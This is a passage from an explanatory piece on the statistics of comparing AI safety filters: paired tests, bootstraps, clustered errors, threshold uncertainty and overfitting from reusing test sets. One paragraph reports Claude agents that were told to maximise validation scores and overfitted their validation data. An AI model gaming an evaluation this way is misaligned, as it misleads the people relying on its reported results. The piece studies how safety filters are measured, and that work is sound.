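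They prefer the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided *p*-value. For the children, that gives 0.070 − 8/256 = 0.039. The mid-*p* test produced false findings 3.5% of the time on average and stayed below 5% in every scenario. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, describes the same test for two classifiers on one dataset and notes that people often prefer mid-*p* for small and moderate samples. For the 30 to 10 split between filters B and A, the exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.002 and the mid-*p* test about 0.001, so the choice hardly matters.

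The *p*-value depends only on how the disagreements split between the two filters. If they split 30 to 10 in B's favor, the *p*-value is the same for a sample of 1,000 outputs as for one of 100,000. But B leads by two percentage points in the smaller sample and by only 0.02 points in the larger one, which is too small to matter. A report should therefore also give the difference and its confidence interval.

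### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the one the team has. The steps are simple:

1. Draw *n* rows at random from the score table, putting each row back after drawing it. Some rows will come up several times and others not at all. Each drawn row keeps the scores of both filters.
2. Calculate the difference between the filters on the drawn rows.
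3. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Keeping each row whole is essential when resampling. Wang compared two training runs of a model on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Resampling each run's results separately often reversed which run was ahead, which made the comparison seem meaningless. Resampling them together put one run ahead by 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's result over five successive versions of the model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

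The bootstrap adds little for a simple difference between two rates, and Miller considers it unnecessary there because the formula gives the same answer on a large sample. It is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as the area under part of a recall curve. For those, the team replaces only the calculation in step 2.

Both methods assume that the team chose the two filters before looking at the scores. If the team picked B because it scored best among forty candidates, part of its lead is luck.

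### Filtering prompts or responses at Microsoft

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the AI interpretability company Goodfire, used these methods to decide where a filter should go. They compared running Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety on the user's prompt, on the model's response, or on both.

Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to severe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with no outside filter running. People labelled every prompt and response, so this one set was enough to compare all three arrangements.

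They counted a turn (one prompt and what the user gets back) as useful if the user received a harmless, relevant response. Response filtering achieved this on 85.68% of turns and prompt filtering on 47.84%. The two arrangements split the turns like this:

| | Prompt filtering: useful | Prompt filtering: not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Response filtering: useful | 573 | 498 |
| Response filtering: not useful | 25 | 154 |

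The difference is (498 − 25)/1,250 = 0.3784, or 37.84 percentage points. The paired variance is 523/1,250 − 0.3784² = 0.275, which gives a standard error of 1.48 points. Treating the arrangements as separate samples gives a variance of 0.8568 × 0.1432 + 0.4784 × 0.5216 = 0.372 and a standard error of 1.73 points. The paired formula gives an interval from 34.9 to 40.7 points. The researchers' bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples, gave an interval from 34.96 to 40.80 points. McNemar's exact test gave a *p*-value below 0.001.

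Pairing removes the variation that the two arrangements share, but they disagreed on 42% of turns, so it reduced the standard error by only about a seventh. About half the prompts were harmful, but the models had answered nearly all of those safely, and only 46 of the 1,250 responses were harmful. The prompt filter therefore blocked hundreds of turns in which the response filter had nothing harmful to block.

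The researchers repeated the comparison on ToxicChat, a public set of prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, and changed nearly everything else as well. GPT-5 wrote the responses, a small open classifier trained on about half of the prompts served as the filter, and graders replaced the human labellers.

| | Microsoft's prompts | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1,250 | 5,654 |
| Useful with response filtering | 85.68% | 92.55% |
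| Useful with prompt filtering | 47.84% | 84.31% |
| Turns favouring response filtering | 498 | 529 |
| Turns favouring prompt filtering | 25 | 63 |
| Share of turns with a disagreement | 42% | 10% |
| Paired standard error | 1.48 points | 0.42 points |
| Unpaired standard error | 1.73 points | 0.60 points |

On ToxicChat, pairing halved the variance, as doubling the sample size would have. Response filtering again did better, by 8.24 points, with a bootstrap interval of 7.43 to 9.09.

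The statistics leave little doubt about the direction of the difference, but its size, 37.84 points, depends partly on what counts as a useful response. In this study, a refusal counts as useful if it engages with the prompt. When the prompt filter blocks a hateful message that the model would have declined politely and at some length, that counts as losing a useful response, though some teams won't consider it much of a loss.

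Refusals of safe prompts are probably closer to what most people mean by a false alarm, and the gap there is far smaller. On Microsoft's prompts, prompt filtering blocked 41 turns with safe prompts and response filtering blocked 26. Running both filters blocked 65, so only two turns were blocked by both. Prompt filtering therefore blocked 39 that response filtering didn't, and response filtering blocked 24 that prompt filtering didn't. The exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08 for this difference, and the mid-*p* test about 0.06, so 1,250 turns weren't enough to establish a difference on this measure. Pairing the results barely helped, because the two arrangements made almost entirely different mistakes. ToxicChat gives firmer evidence, with corresponding counts of 89 and 60 and an exact *p*-value of about 0.02.

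Response filtering also let more harm through, showing users 30 harmful responses in Microsoft's set, against 16 for prompt filtering and 12 for both together. Using both filters shows only the responses that both allow, so those 12 must be among the 30 and the 16. Response filtering therefore did worse than prompt filtering on 18 turns and better on four (exact *p* = 0.004). Hu and colleagues conclude that a team should decide how much harmful exposure it can accept and then pick the most useful arrangement within that limit. This seems right, though a limit near one of these rates would need a larger sample, because each rate is based on a few dozen harmful responses at most.

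### When the filters hardly disagree

Hu and colleagues also tested a system that rewrites flagged responses instead of blocking them. It passes each rewrite through the filter and blocks only those that are flagged again. This raised the share of useful turns from 85.68% to 95.04%. Blocking and rewriting exposed users to the same 30 harmful responses in Microsoft's set and the same 35 on ToxicChat.

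With no disagreements about exposure, McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 1, the standard error formula gives zero, and the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero because no resample contains a disagreement. A reader could mistake these results for evidence that rewriting is exactly as safe as blocking.

Both systems show every response that the filter doesn't flag, so most turns in this comparison could not have differed. All 30 harmful responses were unflagged. Only rewrites that reached the user could have changed the count, and none of the 117 in Microsoft's set was harmful. If a share *r* of rewrites were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 117 would be (1 − *r*)¹¹⁷, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 2.5%. After *n* harmless results, the 95% upper limit on *r* is about 3/*n*.

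So up to 2.5% of rewrites could be harmful without the result being surprising. Among 117 rewrites, that would add about three harmful responses to the 30, a 10% increase. ToxicChat had 202 such rewrites, and the limit is again about three, added to 35. Rewriting can't have reduced exposure in either set, because nobody sees a blocked response.

The researchers point out that to show two systems are equivalent, a team must first decide how large a difference it would tolerate, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Suppose the team would accept one extra harmful response per 1,000 turns. In Microsoft's set, the upper limit on the difference is 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000, so the data don't establish equivalence. On ToxicChat, the limit is 3/5,654, or about 0.5 per 1,000, which does establish equivalence if the grader's labels are right.

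Zero disagreements is the extreme case of a broader problem with small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a reply to Miller's paper, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual intervals on simulated data with known true values. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap was also unreliable, and pairing didn't make either method reliable.

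For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0% and 100%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that starts with a wide range of possible success rates and correlations, then weights them by how well they fit the data. They provide a Python library for this method. They agree with Miller that the usual formulas work with thousands of questions.

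When comparing two filters, though, a sample of thousands can still be small, because only the outputs they disagree on count towards the comparison. If 5,000 outputs contain five disagreements and all five favour B, the exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.0625 and the mid-*p* test gives 0.031. The test that divides B's lead by its standard error gives about 0.025, which overstates the evidence. Good filters tend to agree on nearly all outputs, so this will be common late in a project, when the remaining candidates are all close to the best the team can do.

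### Several outputs per prompt

Teams often save several outputs for each prompt, since an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Outputs from the same prompt resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes a comparison look more precise than it is.

The variance of an average has two parts. Prompts differ from one another, which gives the between-prompt variance σ²_b, and outputs from the same prompt differ too, which gives the within-prompt variance σ²_w. With *N* prompts and *m* outputs for each:

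Var = (σ²_b + σ²_w/*m*)/*N*

Using more outputs per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part, while using more prompts reduces both parts. The formula applies to a single filter's attack success rate. It also applies to the difference between two filters if the variances of *d*ᵢ replace those of the single filter's results.

Miller works through a case in which each question's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. Treat the questions as attack prompts, and suppose a team can afford 5,000 outputs:

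| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Standard error of the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.71 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.08 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1.41 points |

A team that saved ten outputs for each of 500 prompts and treated all 5,000 as independent would report 0.71 points, half the true figure.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule for a fixed number of responses. If more prompts are available at no extra cost, it is best to collect one response for each and use as many prompts as the budget allows. Good attack prompts are rarely free, however. If a prompt costs *c*_p and each output costs *c*_o to generate and label, minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

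*m* = √((σ²_w/σ²_b) × (*c*_p/*c*_o))

Suppose a red-teamer's prompt costs $5 and each output costs $0.50, mostly for labelling. With Miller's variances, the best number of outputs per prompt is √(2 × 10), or between four and five. If the prompts instead come from a public dataset and cost a few cents each, the formula gives less than one, so the team should save one output per prompt.

When the team can't get more prompts, it can still reduce the standard error by sampling more outputs per prompt. With 1,000 prompts and Miller's variances, going from one output per prompt to five reduces the standard error from 1.58 to 1.08 points, but no number of outputs would bring it below 0.91. Wang found larger gains when comparing models on fixed sets of questions, because randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together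 reduced the detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The gains from more outputs are probably smaller for filters that read the same stored outputs, because pairing has already removed some of the randomness in the answers.

To get the right standard error, the team can average *d*ᵢ over each prompt's outputs and treat the prompts as the sample. If prompts have different numbers of outputs, it can use the clustered standard error:

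SE = (1/*n*) √(Σ over prompts of (Σ over that prompt's outputs of (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*))²)

Here *n* is the total number of outputs and *d̄* is the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each prompt and then squares the sum, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other, while unrelated ones tend to cancel. In a bootstrap, the team draws whole prompts with all their outputs. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering by passage made the standard error three times larger.

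Prompts can form clusters too, for example when one person writes many of them or a program produces variants of a single attack. The team should then cluster by the person or the original attack. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school maths problems built from templates. Across samples of 100 problems, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. In the ten-template samples, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

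The standard way to predict how much clustering increases the variance is the design effect, the factor by which the variance is multiplied. It is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Even a low correlation matters when clusters are large. Suppose 7,000 attacks come from 20 red-teamers, 350 each, with a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is about 18, so the 7,000 attacks give about as much information as 380 independent ones.

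Clustered methods also perform poorly with so few clusters. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. On software tasks from two code repositories, intervals from resampling whole repositories contained it 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered intervals were too narrow on small simulated samples.

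Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier data with more sources and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. In the concentrated samples, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for average scores, but only to between 76% and 85% for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The correction may also fall short for an attack success rate that counts a prompt as broken if any attempt works, since that is the same kind of measure.

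### How uncertain the threshold is

All the calculations so far treat the filters' thresholds as fixed. But when a team sets every candidate filter to the same false-positive rate, it estimates that rate from a sample of harmless outputs.

If the team has 10,000 harmless outputs and wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it sets the threshold so that the filter flags ten of them. The Wilson interval for *k* flags in *n* outputs, with *z* = 1.96, is

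(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4))/(*n* + *z*²)

For ten flags in 10,000, this gives 0.054% to 0.184%. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson method gives 0.048% to 0.184%. Both formulas assume a fixed threshold and a random number of flags. Here the team fixes the number of flags and lets the threshold vary, but the uncertainty about the true rate is nearly the same. A filter that the team expects to wrongly refuse 1,000 harmless requests per million could therefore refuse anywhere from about 500 to 1,800.

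This can distort a comparison of recall. Suppose A's true false-positive rate is 0.07% and B's is 0.14%, although both flagged exactly ten of the 10,000 harmless outputs. If doubling the false-positive rate raises recall by three points, B gains three points from its looser threshold, which would be enough to explain its whole lead in the example where it flagged 920 harmful outputs and A flagged 900. Collecting more harmful outputs wouldn't help, because the error comes from the harmless ones.

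Scoring both filters on the same harmless outputs helps only if the same outputs score highest on both. If the two lists of ten mostly overlap, an unusual sample pushes both thresholds in the same direction. But a probe and a text classifier, for instance, may be wrong about quite different conversations. The probe in Anthropic's study made errors on harmless science questions.

The paired bootstrap can include the uncertainty in setting the thresholds. In each round, the team draws a new set of harmless rows, resets both thresholds to flag 0.1% of them, draws a new set of harmful rows and calculates the difference in recall. An interval that keeps the original thresholds leaves out this uncertainty and will often be too narrow. With only ten flagged outputs, resetting the thresholds still gives a rough interval, because every round sets them from the same few high scores.

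Using more harmless outputs is the better solution. A team needs roughly 100 flags to estimate the false-positive rate to within about a fifth of its value, which means 100,000 harmless outputs at a rate of 0.1%. At the earlier prices, generating these outputs would cost $10,000 and scoring them would cost only $100 per candidate, so a team can avoid most of the initial expense by using existing logs of ordinary conversations. If Anthropic's researchers used all of the roughly one million conversations in WildChat, each of their thresholds was based on about 1,000 flags, and the interval would be only 0.094% to 0.106%.

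A team without that much data can compare filters over a range of false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues did this in 2025, using the area under the curve from 0.1% to 10%. On 10,000 harmless outputs, a filter with a 10% false-positive rate flags 1,000. But their logarithmic scale gives half the weight to rates below 1%, where a filter flags fewer than 100.

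## Choosing among many filters with one sample

McNemar's exact test gave a *p*-value of about 0.0022 for filter B's lead over filter A. That figure is right if B was the only alternative to A. If the team tried forty alternatives and B did best, there were forty chances for a filter to beat A by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the *p*-value by the number of comparisons. For forty comparisons, that gives 40 × 0.0022, or about 0.09, which is weak evidence that B is better than A.

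### A list fixed in advance

Similar reasoning gives a margin of error that holds for a whole list of filters at once. Start with one filter and *n* independent stored outputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured rate is more than ε away from the true rate:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

With *k* filters, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the *k* separate chances, or 2*k* exp(−2*n*ε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to β, the risk of failure the team will accept, and solving for ε gives

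ε = √(ln(2*k*/β)/(2*n*))

Here are the margins for 1,000 outputs and a 5% risk:

| Filters tested | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points |

The margin grows slowly with *k* because *k* appears only inside a logarithm. A team testing a hundred filters could bring the margin back to 4.3 points with about 2,250 outputs. For recall, *n* is the number of harmful outputs, not the whole sample. *k* includes every filter the team scored, even those it soon dropped, so it's worth keeping a log of them.

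Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a true rate near 50%. For recalls near 90%, the normal approximation with a Bonferroni correction gives narrower margins of 1.9 percentage points for one filter and 3.3 for a hundred.

These margins hold only if the team fixed the filters independently of the sample, a condition that Blum and Hardt (2015) state for the same bound in *The Ladder*.

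### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a team tests fifty filters on 500 harmful outputs, and all fifty have a true recall of 90%. Each measured recall has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 points. The highest of fifty independent normal draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured recall will be about 93%. The usual 95% interval around 93% runs from 90.8% to 95.2%, which excludes the true value of 90%. The highest measured recall overstates the true recall by about two points with ten filters and about four with a thousand.

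Picking the apparent winner does no harm here, because the filters are equally good. The team only misjudges its filter, expecting it to miss 7% of harmful outputs when it will miss 10%. When the filters differ, the team can make a worse mistake by picking a mediocre filter that got lucky over a better one. But if one filter is far ahead of the rest, it would have won without luck, and its score is hardly inflated.

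The inflation is also smaller when the filters make similar errors. If an unusually hard sample lowers every filter's score by the same amount, it doesn't affect which one wins. When every pair of filters has the same error correlation ρ, the expected inflation for fifty filters is

2.25 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

Filters A and B disagreed on only 4% of harmful outputs, which gives a correlation of about 0.76. Among fifty filters this similar, the best score would be inflated by about 1.5 points instead of three.

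A team can use its score table to estimate how much choosing the best filter inflates that filter's measured recall, without rerunning anything. It splits the rows at random, picks the winner on one half and measures that filter's recall on the other half. The average drop in recall between the halves over a few hundred splits is a reasonable estimate, though somewhat too high because each half is smaller than the full sample. The estimate is valid only if nobody used these rows to design the filters.

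### When earlier scores shape the next filter

Most filter development breaks that condition. Suppose the first three candidates miss attacks written as computer code. The team adds more such attacks to the training data and scores a fourth candidate on the same stored sample. In this case, called adaptive reuse, the fourth filter depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly.

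The team can still calculate a bound, but it has to cover every filter they might have built if the scores had come out differently. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count these filters in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A filter can classify anywhere from 0 to *n* outputs correctly, so each score has *n* + 1 possible values. A team that always responds to the same scores in the same way could therefore reach up to (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) different filters by round *k*. Replacing *k* with this number in the formula gives a margin of 18 points for ten rounds on 1,000 outputs, compared with 5.5 points for ten filters fixed in advance. For a hundred rounds, the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

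These are worst cases, but a simple procedure can cause large errors in practice. Take three filters that guess at random and happen to get three of five outputs right each:

| Output | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | right |
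| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Share right | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The majority vote gets 80% on this sample and will get 50% on new outputs, since all three filters are guessing. The pattern in the table is lucky, but with many filters the gain on the sample becomes reliable. Blum and Hardt's "boosting attack" generates *k* random filters, keeps those that get at least half of the sample right, and takes their majority vote.

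With 100 random filters and 1,000 outputs, about fifty filters survive, and each is right on about 51.3% of the sample. Their majority vote is right on about 57%, which is seven points too high and exceeds the 6.4 points that the bound allows for 100 filters fixed in advance. Picking the best of the 100 would give about 54%. With 1,000 random filters, picking the best gives about 55% and voting gives about 71%.

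Chance raises the sample score of each selected filter by an amount of order 1/√*n*, and a vote of *k* such filters amplifies this shared bias by about √*k*. Combining the filters therefore produces an error of order √(*k*/*n*), as Blum and Hardt prove, while choosing among *k* fixed filters produces an error of order only √(ln *k*/*n*).

Using the same sample to choose a filter's inputs and to test the filter can make it look more accurate than it is. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The researchers kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. Their classifier predicted each label by a vote of the 500 kept attributes most strongly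 correlated with the label in the training set. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out examples, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A team would make the same mistake if it used the stored sample to choose which activations a probe reads, then reported the probe's recall on that sample.

Developers with a score table can also look up which attacks a candidate missed and read them, whereas competition entrants usually see only a total score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much this kind of access matters for Claude agents that develop machine-learning models on their own. They gave some agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never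 seen. The instruction probably contributed as much as the access, but a team under pressure to beat last month's score is in a fairly similar position.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits what developers can learn from part of the data. Applied to filters, it requires the team to split its stored sample into an open set, which developers can study as they like, and a locked set, which only the algorithm can read. The team chooses a tolerance *T*, a noise level and a budget *B*. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

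1. It calculates the candidate's rate on the open set and on the locked set.
2. If the two rates differ by no more than *T* plus some random noise, it returns the open-set rate.
3. Otherwise, it returns the locked-set rate plus some random noise and reduces *B* by one.
4. When *B* reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose *T* is three points and the noise is small. If a candidate has a recall of 94% on the open set and 92% on the locked set, the team gets the answer 94%. A later candidate has a recall of 91% on the locked set but 96% on the open set, because the developers have been fitting their filters to the open set. The team gets an answer close to 91% and uses up one unit of its budget.

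In the first case, the developers learn only that the two sets roughly agree. In the second, the noise hides the effect of any single locked output. Dwork and colleagues borrowed this idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. Because no locked output has much influence on the answers, developers can't use them to fit a filter closely to the locked set.

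Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen error τ of the true rate until *B* candidates have overfitted the open set by more than τ/2. The number of locked outputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a team can ask about very many filters if few of them overfit.

However, the guarantee needs an impractical amount of data. With the constants in the proof, a team that wants answers within five points for 100 candidates, with a budget of ten and a 5% risk of failure, would need about 55 million locked outputs. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, including a tolerance of four points. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result there with 10,000 held-out examples, but the theorem doesn't cover those settings.

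Late in a project, the remaining candidates may differ by less than a point, and an algorithm with a tolerance of four points can't rank them. The team also gives up reading the attacks in the locked set, which is a real loss if the team has only a few hundred harmful outputs.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt try to guarantee less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, only keeps an accurate record of the best score so far, not of every candidate's score. It works with a step size η:

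1. It scores the new candidate on the stored sample.
2. If the score beats the best released score by more than η, it releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

Suppose the step is one point and five candidates have recalls of 88.3%, 88.9%, 90.2%, 89.6% and 90.9%. The team sees 88%, 88%, 90%, 90% and 90%. It never learns that the fourth candidate was worse than the third or that the fifth was slightly better, so it can't build on differences that small.

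The proof counts possible histories, as Mania and colleagues do. The released score can improve at most about 1/η times, so there are far fewer possible sequences of answers than with exact scores. This also reduces the number of possible filters, so the union bound can cover them all. With the best choice of η, the error is of order (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however the team uses the answers. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the algorithm and improved the dependence on sample size from *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4).

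These guarantees are loose too. For 100 candidates and a 5% risk, the original theorem bounds the error at about 19 points with 5,000 outputs and about 7 with 100,000.

Bertran and colleagues get a much tighter margin by releasing even less information. In their version, the developer learns only whether each candidate improved on the best so far, and the procedure stops after a fixed number of improvements. With 50 candidates and seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways to place the improvements, and the logarithm of that number is only about 16. With 5,000 outputs, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 1,000 outputs, it would be 5.3 and 10.5.

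Across eight datasets, Bertran and colleagues found that agents with one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better. So the one-bit version is the most practical of these methods for a filter team, at least if the team's search is similar to the one the agents ran.

Blum and Hardt also offer a version that doesn't require choosing a step size and releases a score only if the improvement is larger than the paired standard error. Filter B's two-point lead over A would easily meet this condition, since the standard error was 0.63 points. Blum and Hardt describe the test as mainly a heuristic, because adaptive choices undermine its assumptions. Still, when they ran the boosting attack on 4,000 labels, the released score stayed within the error expected for the best of *k* random guesses. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts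 machine-learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

The Ladder assumes one developer, or several who all see the same answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the sample size needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the allowed error. If five developers each had a separate Ladder and shared what they learned, they would need about five times as many outputs. Halving the allowed error would take eight times as many outputs.

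Filter teams also usually have several criteria, including high recall on several kinds of attack, few false alarms on ordinary chats and on chemistry questions, and low compute use. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that using several criteria weakens the Ladder's protection. A candidate that sets no record overall may still be the best for some weighting of the criteria, so many more candidates produce new information. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the sample size needed still grows only with ln *k*. But once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of ln *k*, the sample must grow with √*k*, as it must for adaptive questions in general.

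Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the problem on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. An attacker created thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every question to one of two models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. The attack required no new model outputs because Allouah and Duchi could score every router from archived results, just as a filter team scores candidates from a stored sample.

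When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. When it released the separate task scores of every router that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, this happened in 95.2% of trials. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A sensible precaution is to choose one criterion at the start, such as recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and to check the other criteria only for the finalists.

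### Why heavily reused test sets often stay useful

Repeated use of the best-known test sets in machine learning appears to have caused less overfitting than the worst cases would suggest. Researchers have tuned image classifiers against ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two public collections of labelled images, for many years. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both by following the original procedures. According to Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models kept roughly the same order, and differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. Newer models remained ahead, although overfitting should have lowered their accuracy the most because they had more time to adapt to the old test sets. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined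 more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and, as Allouah and Duchi summarise it, found little evidence of severe overfitting.

Mania and colleagues attribute part of this durability to the models' similarity. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the winner's inflation by about a third. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound lets researchers test about 257,000 models fixed in advance and have a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of its true value. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold.

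Another, complementary explanation is that successful methods tend to be simple. Bertran and colleagues had an agent develop a model using validation scores, then summarised its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent given only the summary and the training data could largely match the original result, even though such a short summary can't carry much information about individual validation examples. When the first agent had deliberately exploited the validation data, the rebuilt model lost the advantage. A filter team could run a similar test by having someone who has never seen the stored sample rebuild the winning filter from a two-line description, then checking whether it still wins.

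Fregonara and colleagues measured how much tuning on test data inflates reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five image and text datasets. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, including the random seed, and picked the best combination twice, once using validation data and once using test data. Picking on the test data raised the reported accuracy slightly in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images across training, validation and testing, the average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the model. On MRPC, a language dataset with only 4,076 examples, it was between 1.0 and 1.6 points.

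The rankings stayed the same on CIFAR-10, and on MRPC only one adjacent pair swapped places. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same settings. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they disclose it.

That advice is fair for a ranking in which everyone tunes equally, but tuning is often unequal in filter comparisons. A team may try two hundred versions of its new filter and compare the best with an incumbent that it scores once, which inflates only the new filter's score. Random search is also a mild form of reuse, because no trial depends on the score of an earlier one. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step manual tuning could do more damage.

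### Small samples and rare misses

None of these studies tested a safety filter. The closest task is in one of Bertran and colleagues' eight datasets, where a model is trained to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. That dataset's validation set had 5,000 examples. There are several reasons to expect more trouble with filters.

The most obvious difference from ImageNet is sample size. With 500 harmful outputs and a true recall of 90%, the recall estimate for even a single filter fixed in advance will be off by more than one percentage point almost half the time. ImageNet's test set is large enough that it could be used to measure the accuracy of hundreds of thousands of models to within one point.

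The number of attacks a good filter misses also matters, and small counts are noisy. If fifty equally accurate ImageNet models made independent errors, the luckiest would appear to make about 2% fewer errors than it really does. If fifty filters each let through about 100 of 7,000 attacks on average, roughly the level of the best probe in Anthropic's study, the luckiest would appear to let through 78, or 22% fewer. With 500 harmful outputs and a true recall of 98%, each filter would miss ten on average, but the luckiest of fifty would miss only about four. A team would naturally report that it had cut missed attacks by more than half. Correlated errors would shrink all of these apparent gains, while clusters of similar attacks from the same red-teamer would increase them.

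Developers can also overfit a filter to the harmless outputs that determine its threshold. When ten of 10,000 harmless outputs set the threshold, developers will want to read those ten, and may well add similar conversations to the training data as examples of harmless text. The next version gives those ten lower scores, so the team can lower the threshold, and measured recall goes up. Some of this improvement may be real, but the filter's false-positive rate on new traffic will probably exceed 0.1%.

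Filters, which choose between two classes, also lack a protection that ImageNet models may get from choosing among a thousand. Mania and colleagues cite evidence from Feldman and colleagues (2019) that having many classes makes a test set harder to overfit.

Filters trained on the same synthetic data are probably at least as similar to one another as ImageNet models are. The protection that similarity provides is weakest when the candidates are of different kinds, such as a probe and a text classifier, which are also the candidates most worth combining.

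### The combination weight in Anthropic's study

Cunningham and colleagues tuned α, the weight for combining two filters' scores, on their test set. This is a mild case of the problem, because neighbouring values of α give almost identical filters. Even if they tried a hundred values, they would be far less likely to find a filter that scored well by luck than if they had tried a hundred separate designs.

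For the best pair, equal weights did nearly as well as the tuned α, and tuning can't have inflated the equal-weight result because choosing equal weights requires no data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equal weights let through 50 attacks and the tuned weight lets through 47. If the tuned weight is no better than equal weights, its count is about three too low. A team can avoid this bias by deploying equal weights and reporting 50.

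The researchers used the same exchanges to choose among probe designs and pairs, and this check doesn't cover that choice. Tuning α also favoured every pair over the single filters, which had no weight to tune. But the winning pair did much better than either of its filters alone, and it kept nearly all of that lead with equal weights. So the finding that a probe and a text classifier work well together is probably sound, though the reported attack success rate is probably a little too low.

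### Random seeds and automated search at Google

A random seed determines a probe's starting weights and other random parts of its training, so training the same design with different seeds gives slightly different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes with multiple seeds and selected among the results. If a team trains 20 designs with 50 seeds each and keeps the seed with the best validation score for each design, it has scored 1,000 probes on the validation set, although its results table has only 20 rows.

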